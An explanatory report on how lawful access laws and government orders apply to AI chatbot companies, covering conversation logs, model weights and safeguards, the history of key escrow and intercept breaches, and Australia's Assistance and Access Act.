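# Lawful access laws and AI companies: conversation logs, outputs, model weights and safeguards

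## What is lawful access, and what could it demand of an AI company?

Lawful access is when police or intelligence agencies use a legal power to obtain data or communications. A court-approved wiretap on a drug dealer's phone is lawful access, and so is a subpoena for the name behind an email address. Legislators wrote most of the statutes for telephone companies and later extended some of them to internet and messaging firms. Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), now hold records of what users asked, what the model answered, and when. Investigators want these records for the same reasons they want phone and email records.

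For thirty years the argument over lawful access has mostly been about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Technology*, dates the dispute to the 1990s, when digital and wireless telephones made wiretaps harder to carry out. Since then, police have pressed for exceptional access, a means deliberately built into a system for authorities to read data that its security would otherwise keep from them. Officials tend to call this a front door, while critics call it a back door. The Congressional Research Service points out that nobody has shown how to build one that can be used only in lawful circumstances.

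Much of what a government might demand of an AI company has nothing to do with breaking encryption, though.

### Five kinds of order

A disclosure order makes a company hand over data it already holds. For example, a detective investigating threatening letters might serve OpenAI with a search warrant for one account's chats from March. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives US authorities content, but accepts a subpoena or court order for other data. Content is what someone said, while metadata is data about the exchange, such as who took part, when and from where. In its *Government Requests Report*, Anthropic classifies prompts and replies as content, and a user's name and email address as non-content. Such requests are no longer rare. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content and 620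 for non-content in the first half of 2026.

A preservation order stops a company from deleting specified existing data while a case or request is pending, but does not require it to hand the data over. A US agency that is still preparing its warrant application can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. Christakis (June 2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that these requests quietly prevent users' deletions from taking effect. They cannot recover chats that the company has already erased.

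A retention mandate is a general duty to keep certain data about all users for a set period, without any suspect or case, so that it is available if somebody asks for it later. Australian telecommunications companies must keep a particular set of data for at least two years, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Data retention obligations*. In 2015 guidance for the industry, which Home Affairs now hosts, the Attorney-General's Department listed six categories: the subscriber, the source of a communication, its destination, its time and duration, its type, and the location of the equipment. For a mobile call, that means the two numbers, the time and length of the call, and the cell towers at either end, but not what was said.

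Capability mandates require a company to build or maintain the technical means of complying with future orders. The standard American example is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. But according to the Congressional Research Service, police cannot dictate the design of a carrier's equipment, a carrier need not decrypt what it has no ability to decrypt, and the Act does not cover "information services" such as websites. A chatbot on a web page looks much more like a website than a telephone carrier, although regulators later extended CALEA to some broadband and internet telephone services.

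Finally, a government may order a company to alter a product. In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's software, without the usual limits on passcode guesses, so that the FBI could get into a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple did not hold the data on the phone, so the FBI wanted engineering work from it. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way in. For an AI company, the equivalent might be an order to switch off one of a model's refusals, or to make a filter report everyone who types a certain phrase.

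### One prompt, from keyboard to deletion

A man asks ChatGPT how much antifreeze would kill a dog. He may be worried because his own dog has just licked some off the garage floor, or he may want to poison a neighbour's dog that barks all night.

On the phone, his question is readable text. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can read it and his saved chats. When he presses send, the app encrypts the question. This is called encryption in transit, and it usually uses TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. His mobile carrier and whoever runs the café's wifi can't read the question, but they can still see that the phone contacted OpenAI, and when.

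That protection ends when the question reaches the provider's servers or a contractor's. For example, businesses that build on OpenAI's models send their requests through an API, an interface between one company's software and another's. OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses. Once decrypted, the question is readable on machines that the provider or its contractors control. An ordinary service has to decrypt the question because the model cannot work on encrypted text.

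Filters check the question, the reply or both. A filter is often a classifier, a model that scores text or images for signs of forbidden use. For uploaded images, Anthropic (2026) also uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. A classifier may well score a question about poisoning a dog, and that score can be kept as a record. The logs that OpenAI keeps to monitor abuse of its API may contain classifier outputs as well as prompts and replies.

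The provider's computers then turn the question into numbers and run them through the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The model produces the reply piece by piece. Answering a question does not change the weights, but the computers can keep a cache of intermediate results to avoid repeating work. OpenAI may store these results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run its API models.

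The lasting record of an exchange is the conversation log, which stores the prompts and replies with account and time data. In the first part of his study (March 2026), Christakis lists other data a provider may hold about an exchange, including uploaded files, voice recordings, IP addresses, device identifiers, rough location, facts that the chatbot has stored about the user, and safety flags. Providers normally protect stored data with encryption at rest, which prevents a thief from reading a stolen disk. The provider usually holds the key, however, so it can still decrypt the data if a court orders it to.

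People may also read the log. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors see users' content for four purposes: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google has human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and it detaches these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

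Then the man deletes the chat. It vanishes from his screen at once. The provider's copy takes longer.

### How long providers keep conversations

For personal accounts, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice give these periods:

| Service | Saved chats | After the user deletes a chat | Longer periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
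| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Erasure within 30 days | Chats already separated from the account; security or legal obligations |
| Claude | User can delete at any time | Erasure within 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their safety scores up to 7; training copies without the user's identity up to 5 years, if the user allows training |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Removal starts at once | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

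A ChatGPT user who never deletes anything leaves a record going back to the day they signed up. Temporary modes shorten the retention period but don't eliminate it. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours.

Exceptions to the standard retention periods matter more to an investigator than the periods themselves. At Anthropic, the conversations that an automated system rates as most suspicious can be kept the longest. Google keeps reviewed chats even after the user deletes them, but does not link them to the user's account, so a warrant for that account probably would not produce them.

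Business customers get different terms. By default Anthropic, in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, promises to delete API prompts and replies within 30 days, and OpenAI keeps its abuse logs for the same period. Some customers have arranged zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompt nor reply after answering. Since June 2026 Anthropic, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, arguing that some attacks only become visible across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption, described in *Covered Models*, while Anthropic builds a system that lets them store the monitoring data themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, kept the zero retention option in *Offering Zero Data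 Retention for frontier models* (2026) and previewed automated checks that can look across related requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child abuse material.

Anthropic gives safety as its reason for keeping those 30 days of prompts. A warrant reaches a safety log as easily as any other.

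### Why handing over a log needs no back door

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption for messages between people. Only the users hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages or hand over their contents in response to a warrant. US judges authorised 2,101 wiretaps in 2023, and investigators encountered encryption in 472 of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, they failed to decrypt the content in 425 of those cases, about 90 percent. End-to-end encryption is behind much of the demand for exceptional access.

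The company behind an ordinary hosted chatbot receives the user's messages itself rather than carrying them to somebody else. Stanford CIS (2026), a legal research centre, compares chatting with an AI to visiting a website, where a browser exchanges data with a server and there is a computer rather than a human at the other end. However well the app encrypts the connection, the company can read the messages because the user sent them to it.

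To comply with a disclosure order, the provider looks up an account and exports the file. This weakens no encryption and adds nothing to the product. People still have strong reasons to object to a careless order. EFF, a digital rights group, points to prompts about getting abortion pills or escaping an abusive relationship, and argues that police need a warrant for any chat log. Its objection is about privacy and legal process. The cryptographers warn that access built for police will let other people in, which applies much more strongly where the provider cannot read the chat. Christakis gives an example of such a system, the WhatsApp mode for talking to Meta's AI that Meta launched in May 2026.

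### Logs, outputs, weights and safeguards

An order might target conversation logs, outputs, model weights or safeguards. These differ greatly in what a detective investigating the death of a neighbour's dog could learn from them.

The most obvious thing to demand is the conversation log. It would show which account asked about antifreeze, when, perhaps from which IP address, and what the model replied. It would not prove who was using the phone, why they asked, or what they did afterwards. The rest of the conversation might help. If the next question was which vet was open at that hour, the user was probably worried about a pet, and the detective could probably drop that lead.

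An output is whatever the model produced, such as text, an image or code. Police may well find an output, for example a threatening letter or a faked photograph, before they know of any account. It may show signs that a machine made it, but it does not normally identify the person who requested it. To trace it to that person, investigators need either a mark that the provider put in the output or a matching log entry.

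Model weights are a poor source of evidence about any person. An agency with a copy could run and alter the model, and could ask it the antifreeze question a thousand times, but it would not learn who else had asked, because the weights contain no list of users or archive of conversations. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and Christakis found that all five chatbot services he compared train on consumer chats by default, so a fragment of somebody's chat could in principle resurface. Even so, an agency would have almost no chance of finding out what one particular man typed this way. A government that wanted weights would more likely want them for what the model can do.

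Safeguards are anything that stops a model from giving certain help, such as refusals trained into it, filters around it, and checks on who may open an account. Changing them affects what the model will do next, for one user or for all of them, but reveals nothing about the past. A new filter could also collect evidence from then on. Providers store the scores that existing filters have already produced, so a disclosure order can cover them like any other record.

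### When the model runs on the user's own machine

All of this assumes that the model runs on a company's servers. But some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a good enough computer can download a copy and run it at home. If the man had asked his question that way, his prompt could have stayed on his laptop. No provider would have filtered it, logged it or shown it to a reviewer, and a warrant served on the developer would not have produced the conversation, because the developer would never have received it.

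The program that runs the model may still save a chat history on the laptop's disk, and if the model searched the web for its answer, the search company may hold the query. To read that history, the police would have to seize the laptop and get past its encryption, just as they would for a private diary in a text file. Nobody needs an order to obtain weights that are already public, and the developer cannot restore a safeguard that the owner of a downloaded copy has removed.

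In some arrangements, a third company holds the data. If a person runs a published model on a rented server, the server's owner holds the disk, though it may not be able to read the contents. Many businesses also use a developer's model through another company's cloud. Anthropic says that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the retained prompts and replies stay in Amazon's cloud. An investigator who wants them may therefore have to start with Amazon.

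## Why do cryptographers say access for police weakens security for everyone?

Cryptographers worked out most of their case against police access in the 1990s, during a dispute over key escrow. In a key escrow system, someone other than the user keeps a spare key, or the means of recovering one, so that police with a warrant can decrypt what they intercept. The US government designed such a system and brought it to market as the Clipper chip.

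### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it partly by agreeing to buy many of the devices itself. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, learned of the scheme from the *New York Times*.

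The government announced the chip in April 1993. The next year Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, explained how it was supposed to work. Smid managed the escrow programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. The steps were roughly these:

1. A secure facility gave each chip a serial number and a secret unit key of its own. It split the unit key into two parts, either of which was useless alone. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to a division of the Treasury, which at first kept them on floppy disks in safes.
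2. When two people made an encrypted call, their devices agreed on a fresh session key for that call.
3. Each chip sent a short block of data ahead of the conversation. The block held the session key, encrypted under the unit key, along with the serial number and a checksum, which is a short code for detecting tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block under a family key that all Clipper chips shared.
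4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the block passed its check.
5. Police tapping the line recorded the block with the scrambled call, opened the block with the family key, and read the serial number.
6. They presented the serial number and proof of their legal authority to both agencies, which released their parts. Together these gave the unit key, the unit key unlocked the session key, and the session key unlocked the conversation.

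To guard against abuse, the designers prevented any single official from decrypting a call, required the police to erase the unit key when their authorisation ran out, and required an audit record of every step. But a unit key could decrypt every call made with that chip, so once the police had it, only their own equipment and rules limited them to the calls covered by the warrant.

In 1994 Blaze found a flaw while experimenting with a card that the NSA had given him, which used the same escrow system. The checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possible values, so a user could try blocks until the chip accepted one that was useless to the police. Denning and Smid replied that this would take about 42 minutes, far too long for a phone call, and that production cards could lock up after too many bad guesses. That seems a fair answer for phone calls. The flaw is evidence that the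 NSA's own engineers could get an escrow system wrong, but not that escrow exposes innocent people, because it helped users hide from the police rather than helping thieves spy on users.

Clipper would probably have failed anyway, because it required a special chip when software could already encrypt data at almost no cost. Only AT&T ever built a full product around it. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up on escrow and relaxed the export rules it had used to promote escrow.

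### The argument, premise by premise

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists published a general report on schemes of this kind. In the second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) examined what any system would have to be like to give police fast, secret access to everybody's encrypted data, leaving aside how much police would benefit. All eleven wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) with four new co-authors, after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had renewed the demand for access.

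Storing keys for the police undoes forward secrecy, in which a service makes a new key for each session and destroys it afterwards. If a thief records a company's encrypted traffic for five years, then breaks in and steals its keys, forward secrecy limits the thief to reading what passes between the break-in and its discovery, because the older keys no longer exist. An escrow system has to keep those older keys, or encrypt copies of them with a long-lived master key, so that the police can decrypt last year's messages. A thief who steals the master key can then read all five years of recorded traffic.

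Key escrow also undermines authenticated encryption, which uses one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has forged it. An escrow agent who holds that key can write messages as well as read them. A defendant could then say in court that the police wrote a threatening message used as evidence.

Giving police access makes a system more complex, and complexity creates security flaws. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues described how a centre that recovers encryption keys for police would handle a single request. It would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then recover the right key, send it securely and keep a record. US rules proposed at the time would have required it to respond within two hours, day or night, and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the country might have made requests. By 2015 the group was also worried that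 hundreds of thousands of software developers would each have to build an access feature. Outsiders would find the feature hard to test because police would use it in secret.

The access point becomes a concentrated target, because stealing a master key might expose everyone's messages rather than those on one phone. The key can be split, as Clipper's was, or locked in a vault with no network connection, but police want quick answers, and each time they get one, somebody has to put the parts together on a working machine. Whoever runs the system can also be bribed or blackmailed.

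Once a company builds an access system for one government, other governments will demand to use it. Abelson and colleagues ask whether a British developer whose messaging app has users in China must give access to the Chinese police. A company that has never built an access system can truthfully say it has nothing to offer, but after building one for the US or UK government, it can say only that it is unwilling to share it. The problem can start with a friendly government, as in the UK's dispute with Apple over encrypted iCloud backups, which became public in 2025.

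None of this proves that exceptional access is impossible. Cryptographers accept that escrow works tolerably well inside a company, where an employer keeps spare keys to its staff's laptops. They argue that the danger grows with secrecy, speed and scale, all of which police ask for. That is a judgement about engineering and institutions, so what has happened to real access systems is relevant evidence.

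### Athens, Juniper and Salt Typhoon

The best-documented case comes from Greece. Between August 2004 and March 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs how they did it. Vodafone's telephone switches, made by Ericsson, contained software for lawful wiretaps, which copies a call as it happens and sends the copy to a second line meant for the police. The intruders planted about 6,500 lines of code in the switches that used the wiretapping software to send copies to their own mobile phones.

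Ericsson also sold a management program in which operators entered each authorised tap. An auditor could compare that list with the taps actually running to find any without a matching request. Vodafone had received the wiretap function in a 2003 software upgrade but had not bought this program, which would normally have controlled it. The intruders' taps were discovered only because a botched update by the intruders left some text messages undelivered.

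In Athens, intruders abused a wiretap function built for police, though Vodafone had received it in an upgrade rather than under a Greek order. A presidential decree on interception procedures took effect only after the taps had ended. A supporter of police access could reasonably argue that a properly managed system would have caught the intruders sooner. Bellovin, who co-wrote the 1997 report, himself treated the importance of logging as a main lesson in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007). But the planted code also hid itself from Vodafone's technicians and could switch off the transaction log. According to Abelson and colleagues, the NSA also examined switches built to meet government wiretap requirements and found security problems in every one.

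In a larger scandal in Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of some 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, politicians and journalists. The insiders probably did it for money.

In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into the software of its NetScreen devices, which organisations use to encrypt traffic between sites. The devices drew their encryption keys from a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Anyone who knows the number *d* for which P = *d*Q can take about 30 bytes of the generator's output, work out its internal state, and predict its later output, including encryption keys. Whoever picks Q can pick it so as to know *d*, but nobody else can feasibly compute *d*.

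The intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that it had been vulnerable to this attack since a 2008 release. They put their own Q into a real device and decrypted a connection. They describe the design as in effect an exceptional access system in which Q is the lock and *d* is the key, so replacing Q amounted to changing the lock.

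In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a nation-state hacking unit and denied that Dual EC had caused or aided the intrusion. That may well be true of how the hackers got in, but once they were inside, Dual EC meant they needed to change only a few numbers. The scale of the damage is unknown. In its original notice, quoted in part in PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks*, the company said it had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, but someone who records traffic and decrypts it elsewhere leaves no trace on the device. No publicly known law required Juniper to use Dual EC, so the case is only analogous to mandated access.

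In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese state-backed hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other US carriers. It said the group might have had access for months to the carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, listened in on a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. By the end of December the White House had counted nine victim companies.

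CALEA requires US carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps, so Salt Typhoon reached material connected with a mandated access system. The public record does not show that the hackers got in through that system or used it to start their own wiretaps. Many of the failures were in ordinary security. A White House official said that a single administrator's account at one carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers. In December, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which police complain about.

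Abelson and colleagues note that Chinese hackers who broke into Google gained access to its database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which Chinese agents the Americans were watching. The case didn't involve encryption or wiretap equipment, but it is the closest to an AI company's position, because any AI company that keeps a list of the accounts police have asked about has a smaller version of that database.

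### What investigators lose

The police request for access is understandable. For most of the twentieth century, a judge who authorised a wiretap could expect the police to hear the conversation. James Comey, then the FBI's director, argued in 2014 that companies should address the security risks of interception while designing a product, because a later fix would be worse and might be impossible. David Cameron said in January 2015 that Britain should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

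The police have exaggerated the threat from encryption before. In 1992 the FBI predicted that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. This did not happen. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it did not keep them from the evidence in any of the six. In 2018 the FBI also admitted that it had badly overcounted the locked phones it could not open. It had claimed there were nearly 7,800, but the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

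But the 2010 figures that sceptics quote are out of date. By 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, encryption was defeating investigators in about a fifth of authorised wiretaps. Even that may understate the problem, because police have little reason to apply for a wiretap they expect to be unreadable. But a case can still succeed when a wiretap fails. Blaze explained the low early figures by saying that readable text, or the key to it, is nearly always on some computer that investigators can get at by other means. Chatbot logs are a large new source of such readable text.

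### Proposed ways out

In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* made no recommendation for or against exceptional access, but offered eight questions to ask about any proposal. They included whether it would work at the scale and speed that police want, how it would affect security, what it would cost, how it would fit with other countries' laws, and who would oversee it. EFF objected that the committee had conflated whether governments should require access with how they might do so. The objection has some merit, because a list of design questions can make a bad idea look like an unfinished one. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could decide whether to require access without asking these questions, and Abelson and colleagues had ended with a much longer list of similar ones.

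Later that year Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested a way to give police access without stored keys. A messaging company usually controls the directory that tells each phone who is in a conversation, so it could add the police to a suspect's chat without the suspect knowing. The messages would remain encrypted from end to end, but the police would receive them too. Like client-side scanning, in which the user's own phone checks material before encrypting it, this method leaves the encryption unchanged and changes the software around it.

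In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, replied to the proposal in an open letter. They argued that the messaging company would have to deceive users about who was in the chat and suppress the usual notice that someone had joined. Users rely on this information to know whom they are talking to, and hackers or a dishonest employee could exploit the same change. Levy answered that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

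Part of the older argument does not apply to the GCHQ idea. The extra participant sees only messages sent after joining, so nobody has to store old keys and the system keeps forward secrecy. But software on millions of phones would still contain a hidden way to add a participant whom users cannot see, and every government where the company operates would know about it.

In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Bellovin, Blaze, Clark and Landau argued that police with a warrant should get into a suspect's device by exploiting flaws its software already has, instead of having companies create new ones for everybody. They also wanted police to report the flaws to the software's makers, who could then fix them. The FBI got into the San Bernardino phone essentially by exploiting an existing flaw, without Apple's help.

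Both investigators and security researchers objected to the proposal. Investigators say that hacking is slow, expensive and sometimes unsuccessful, and that a small-town police department can hardly keep a team of hackers. Security researchers worry that agencies will keep software flaws secret rather than report them. In 2017 criminals and spies got hold of an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. It became part of WannaCry, malware that locked up computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Still, lawful hacking has one advantage over escrow: police have to spend effort on each target, which discourages them from searching everybody.

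### What a 1% risk adds up to

A small yearly risk of compromise accumulates the longer an access point stays in place. Suppose an access point has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, independent of other years. The chance that it gets through twenty years safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 18%.

The 1% is made up, and nobody has good data for estimating the true figure. The calculation also leaves out the risk that already existed. If a provider that stores readable chats has a 1% yearly chance of a serious breach, and a police portal independently adds another 1%, the chance of a serious breach over twenty years rises from 18% to about 33%, so the portal adds about 15 percentage points. If the provider could not otherwise have read the data, the access point may account for nearly all of the risk.

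It also matters whether the figure stays at 1%. The best official evidence comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. In April it reviewed tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. On some runs the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and it was the first to link such steps into a whole intrusion by itself. It kept improving as the testers gave it more computing power. ASD added that researchers had used cheap models that anyone can download to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws, and that defenders could no longer assume hostile actors would be many months behind.

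However, the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and the model often got stuck where the network was divided into separate zones. AI also helps defenders. Mozilla used the same model to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single release of Firefox. ASD did not estimate the yearly chance of a breach, and these findings don't provide an estimate either. At 2% a year, the chance of a breach over twenty years would be 33%, and at 5% it would be 64%. If better defences cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, it would be just under 10%.

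On balance, stronger AI probably makes a standing access point riskier. Models have improved since April, and an access point built today has to withstand attackers in the 2040s. Dividing a network into separate zones seems effective against AI attackers, but a portal that thousands of police officers can use at short notice is hard to isolate. A company can use AI to search its own portal for flaws, but it will get less help from outsiders if the law requires it to keep the portal secret.

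### Which premises depend on encryption

Abelson and colleagues wrote that their analysis also covers systems that give police direct access to readable data, such as an automated connection to a social network. Most chatbot providers can already read their users' chats, so only some of the analysis's premises apply to them, as explained below.

These concern encryption alone:

- Stored keys undo forward secrecy. A provider that keeps a readable log has no forward secrecy to lose in that log.
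- Whoever holds the key to authenticated encryption can forge messages as well as read them.

These concern any standing access point, whether or not the data is encrypted:

- Added complexity breeds flaws. The worry is slight when an employee exports one account's file by hand, and serious when police can connect directly and search for themselves.
- The access point becomes a concentrated target, for insiders as well as hackers.
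- Other governments will demand to use it.

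## What can Australia order under its Assistance and Access Act?

On the last sitting day of 2018, Australia's Parliament passed the law usually called the Assistance and Access Act. It gave police and intelligence agencies new powers to get technical help from technology companies, but banned them from demanding a "systemic weakness". The Act put its best-known powers in Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997*.

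Part 15 covers the help an agency may need once it has permission to read a suspect's messages, but it does not grant that permission. The help might include an explanation of a file format or a new tool for exporting data.

### Requests, assistance notices and capability notices

As the Act stood on 4 April 2025, agencies could seek help in three ways:

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
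| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives it | The head of ASIO (domestic security), ASIS (foreign intelligence), ASD or an interception agency | The head of ASIO or an interception agency | The Attorney-General, when one of those heads asks and the communications minister approves |
| Does it bind the company? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it can cover | Existing abilities or new ones | Existing abilities only | Existing abilities or new ones |
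| How long it lasts | 90 days unless it gives another date | 90 days by default, 12 months at most | 180 days by default, 12 months at most |

The interception agencies are the federal police, state and Northern Territory police, and various crime and anti-corruption commissions. An agency can extend a notice if the company agrees, and can replace an expired notice with an identical one even if the company objects.

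Suppose police in Sydney are investigating a poisoning and have a warrant for a suspect's chatbot account, but the company sends a file of safety scores they don't understand. The police could ask the company to explain the scores and, if it refused, compel it to do so with a technical assistance notice. If the company had no tool for exporting the account's chats, it would have to build one only if it received a technical capability notice.

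Police can use these powers for any offence with a maximum sentence of three years or more. This threshold is lower than the one for interception warrants, which are generally for offences carrying at least seven years (Department of Home Affairs, 2026). ASIO can use the powers to safeguard national security, with no sentence threshold.

Whoever gives a request or notice must be satisfied that it is reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. The Attorney-General must normally allow the company at least 28 days to respond before giving a capability notice. The company can ask for an assessment by a security-cleared technical expert and a former judge, who must give the greatest weight to whether the notice would create a systemic weakness. The Attorney-General must consider their report but does not have to follow it.

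A company that defies a notice faces a civil penalty of up to 47,619 penalty units, the units in which Australian law sets fines. That is about A$15.7 million by the conversion in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The maximum may have changed, since the Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Triple Zero Custodian and Emergency Calling Powers) Act 2025* raised civil penalties in the Telecommunications Act in October 2025. Phone and internet carriers come under a separate penalty rule. A company need only comply as far as it can, and the government normally covers its reasonable costs. It also has a defence if complying would mean doing something in a foreign country that breaks that country's law, which could matter a great deal to American AI companies.

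The secrecy rules apply even to voluntary requests. An employee who reveals one without authority can go to prison for up to five years. The offence also covers revealing whether a notice exists, even if the answer is no. Employees can still talk to lawyers and oversight bodies. The company may publish how many requests and notices of each type it received over a period of at least six months, but may not break the totals down by agency.

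### Which AI companies the Act covers

Agencies can use these powers on any "designated communications provider", a term that covers fifteen kinds of business. The most important kind for AI is a provider of an "electronic service" that has "one or more end-users in Australia". The law defines an electronic service as one that lets end-users access material over a carriage service (roughly, a phone or internet connection), or that delivers material to them over one. Material can be text, data, sound, images or anything else. Websites count as electronic services, but broadcasting does not.

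This definition easily covers a hosted chatbot, even though it never mentions AI. Someone in Perth types a question into ChatGPT and receives text over the internet. A lawyer might argue that people can only "access" material that already exists, whereas a model composes its reply on the spot, but the definition also covers a service that "delivers material", which a chatbot does.

The Act also covers API providers, though the legal basis depends on the customer. An Australian business that sends prompts directly to Anthropic's API is probably an end-user, but Part 15 does not define the term. The Act separately covers anyone whose service "facilitates" an electronic service with an Australian end-user. If a developer in Texas builds a homework app on the API and one student in Perth uses it, the app is an electronic service and the API facilitates it, so the Act's wording covers Anthropic.

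The same wording covers a cloud host that rents servers to the homework app, but an agency can only seek help connected with a provider's "eligible activities", meaning the business that brings the provider under the Act. An agency could therefore ask the host about the servers, but presumably could not ask it to retrain a customer's model, although that is also an inference.

The Act is hardest to apply to developers who publish open weights. If people download the weights from the developer's own website, the website is an electronic service and the weights are material in the form of data, so the Act's text seems to cover the developer. If another company hosts the download, coverage depends on whether weights are software, because the Act covers companies that develop or supply software that can be installed on a computer connected to an Australian network. The program that runs a model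 is obviously software, but the weights are a file of numbers, which is less obviously software. A court would probably treat the two together, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

Covering such a developer would be of little practical use to an agency, because it can't see or change what happens on other people's machines. The developer could still explain how the model works.

### What an agency can ask for

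A technical assistance notice can only require things on a list in the Act. Voluntary requests can go beyond the list. These items matter most for AI companies:

- **Removing electronic protection** that the company applied, or that someone applied for it. Electronic protection includes encryption and authentication, so a company holding the keys to its stored logs could have to decrypt one account's chats. Whether it also includes a model's refusals is much less clear.
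- **Giving technical information**, which the Act leaves undefined. It would surely include how the company stores chats and what its safety scores mean.
- **Installing or using software or equipment**, possibly including an agency's own software on the company's servers.
- **Telling an agency about changes** to a service, if they affect a warrant. A provider might have to warn police that it was about to move a suspect's account to zero data retention.
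- **Modifying any characteristic of a service.** This is the broadest item. For example, a company could have to record more detail about what one account does.
- **Substituting one service for another**, such as quietly connecting a suspect to a separate copy of the chatbot.
- **Concealing covert work** by the authorities. This item does not extend to making false statements or behaving dishonestly.

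The limit on concealment is relevant to the complaint that GCHQ's plan for encrypted chats would make companies deceive their users. An Australian agency could ask a company to hide a substitution, but could not use the concealment item to make it lie about one. If the suspect asked customer support whether police were reading the account, the staff would presumably decline to answer, because they could not legally say yes and this item could not make them say no.

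A capability notice cannot make a company develop the ability to remove electronic protection, but it can make the company use an ability it already has. This limit therefore does little for a chatbot provider that can decrypt its own logs. Without a new Act of Parliament, the Home Affairs Minister can also expand the kinds of help that companies may have to build new tools to provide, although the ban on systemic weaknesses would still apply.

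### The ban on systemic weaknesses

No request or notice may have the effect of making a company "implement or build" a systemic weakness into "a form of electronic protection", or of stopping the company from fixing one. A request or notice has no legal force to the extent that it would do either. The same ban covers a "systemic vulnerability", whose definition differs by only one word.

The definition begins with a weakness that "affects a whole class of technology". Part 15 does not specify how large a class is, so it might be all encrypted messaging apps or a single app. If the class is all encrypted messaging apps, a flaw in every copy of WhatsApp might not qualify, because Signal users would be unaffected.

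The Act does not treat a weakness as systemic if someone has "selectively introduced" it to "one or more target technologies" that are "connected with a particular person". A target technology can be a particular service, so far as that person uses it or is likely to, directly or indirectly. It can also be a particular device, the software on it or an update to that software. It is "immaterial whether the person can be identified", so police could target the phone of a suspect whose name they don't know.

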